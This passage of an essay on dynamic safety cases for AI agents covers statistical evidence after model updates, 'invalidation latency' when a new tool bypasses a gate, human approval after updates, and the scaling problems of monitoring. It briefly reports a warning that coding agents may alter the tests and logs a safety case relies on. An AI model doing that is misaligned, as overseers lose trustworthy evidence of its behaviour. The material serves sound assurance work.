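Lee and colleagues propose a standard claim for updates: "AI system X remains acceptably safe after update U." The evidence includes a controlled update procedure, indicators that stay within preset limits, and a comparison showing no statistically significant decline from the previous version. Finding no significant decline doesn't prove there was none, because there may be too few tests to detect it. A new version that breaks a rule in 10% of cases has a 12% chance of passing 20 tests without a violation, and even a few violations might not be statistically significant. The operator should instead set the largest acceptable increase in violations and run enough tests to rule out a larger one, as Lee and colleagues recommend for comparisons with a human process.

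Expiry works only if somebody notices the change. In *Accountable partial understanding*, Dykstra (2026) proposes measuring "invalidation latency", which is how long the organisation takes after a change to recognise that its earlier evidence no longer applies. Auditors can measure it by altering a prompt, changing a tool's permissions or cutting off a data source, then watching which claims the system marks as affected. If the phone company takes six hours to notice a new tool that bypasses its gate, and handles 300 calls an hour, 1,800 calls take place under a guarantee that no longer holds.

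Dykstra also recommends narrowing an agent's authority when there is less evidence to support it. After a model update, the phone company could require a person to approve each sale until it has enough new certificates. If an outside provider can change the model without notice, the company should record the model version with every run. If the provider does not disclose the version, the company can give its claims a fixed expiry date, although it would still miss a model change made the next day.

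### Problems of scale

*Towards Dynamic Safety Cases for Cobots* (Buysse, Tloul and colleagues, 2025), a study of robots that work alongside people, describes practical applications of dynamic safety cases as scarce. Herd and Heinemann apply their rule to only one claim in a small argument. They acknowledge that the thresholds may need extensive tuning and that running the monitors and updates in real time could strain existing systems. Their calculation treats successive windows as independent, although a partly hidden cone may stay hidden from one window to the next.

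Updating the argument is harder than updating the counts. A program can easily add up the 20,000 verdicts that twenty rules and 1,000 calls a day produce, but somebody has to decide which claims a new tool or a reworded policy affects. Abeywickrama and colleagues cite earlier research that found this work largely manual, expensive and prone to error. Methods for tracing the effects of a change also tended to be too pessimistic, which would lead an operator to repeat checks that were still valid. Their own design sorts claims into valid, invalid and uncertain after a change, and schedules new checks by cost and importance to safety. Lee and colleagues add that teams can struggle with the volume of evidence and lack mature tools and standards. Dykstra warns that agents that write software may change the tests and logs the case relies on.

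When a rule seldom applies, evidence of compliance can go out of date before enough of it accumulates. Even if 7% of calls involved an ended contract, as in Huang's runs, collecting the 299 clean cases needed for a 1% bound would take about 4,300 calls. If only one real call in 1,000 involves an ended contract, a company that handles 10,000 calls a week and changes its prompt weekly would see about ten relevant calls between changes, too few to rule out a violation rate of 25% even if all ten were clean. The company could test each new version on simulated calls with ended contracts, or rely on a gate, whose tests remain valid when only the prompt changes.
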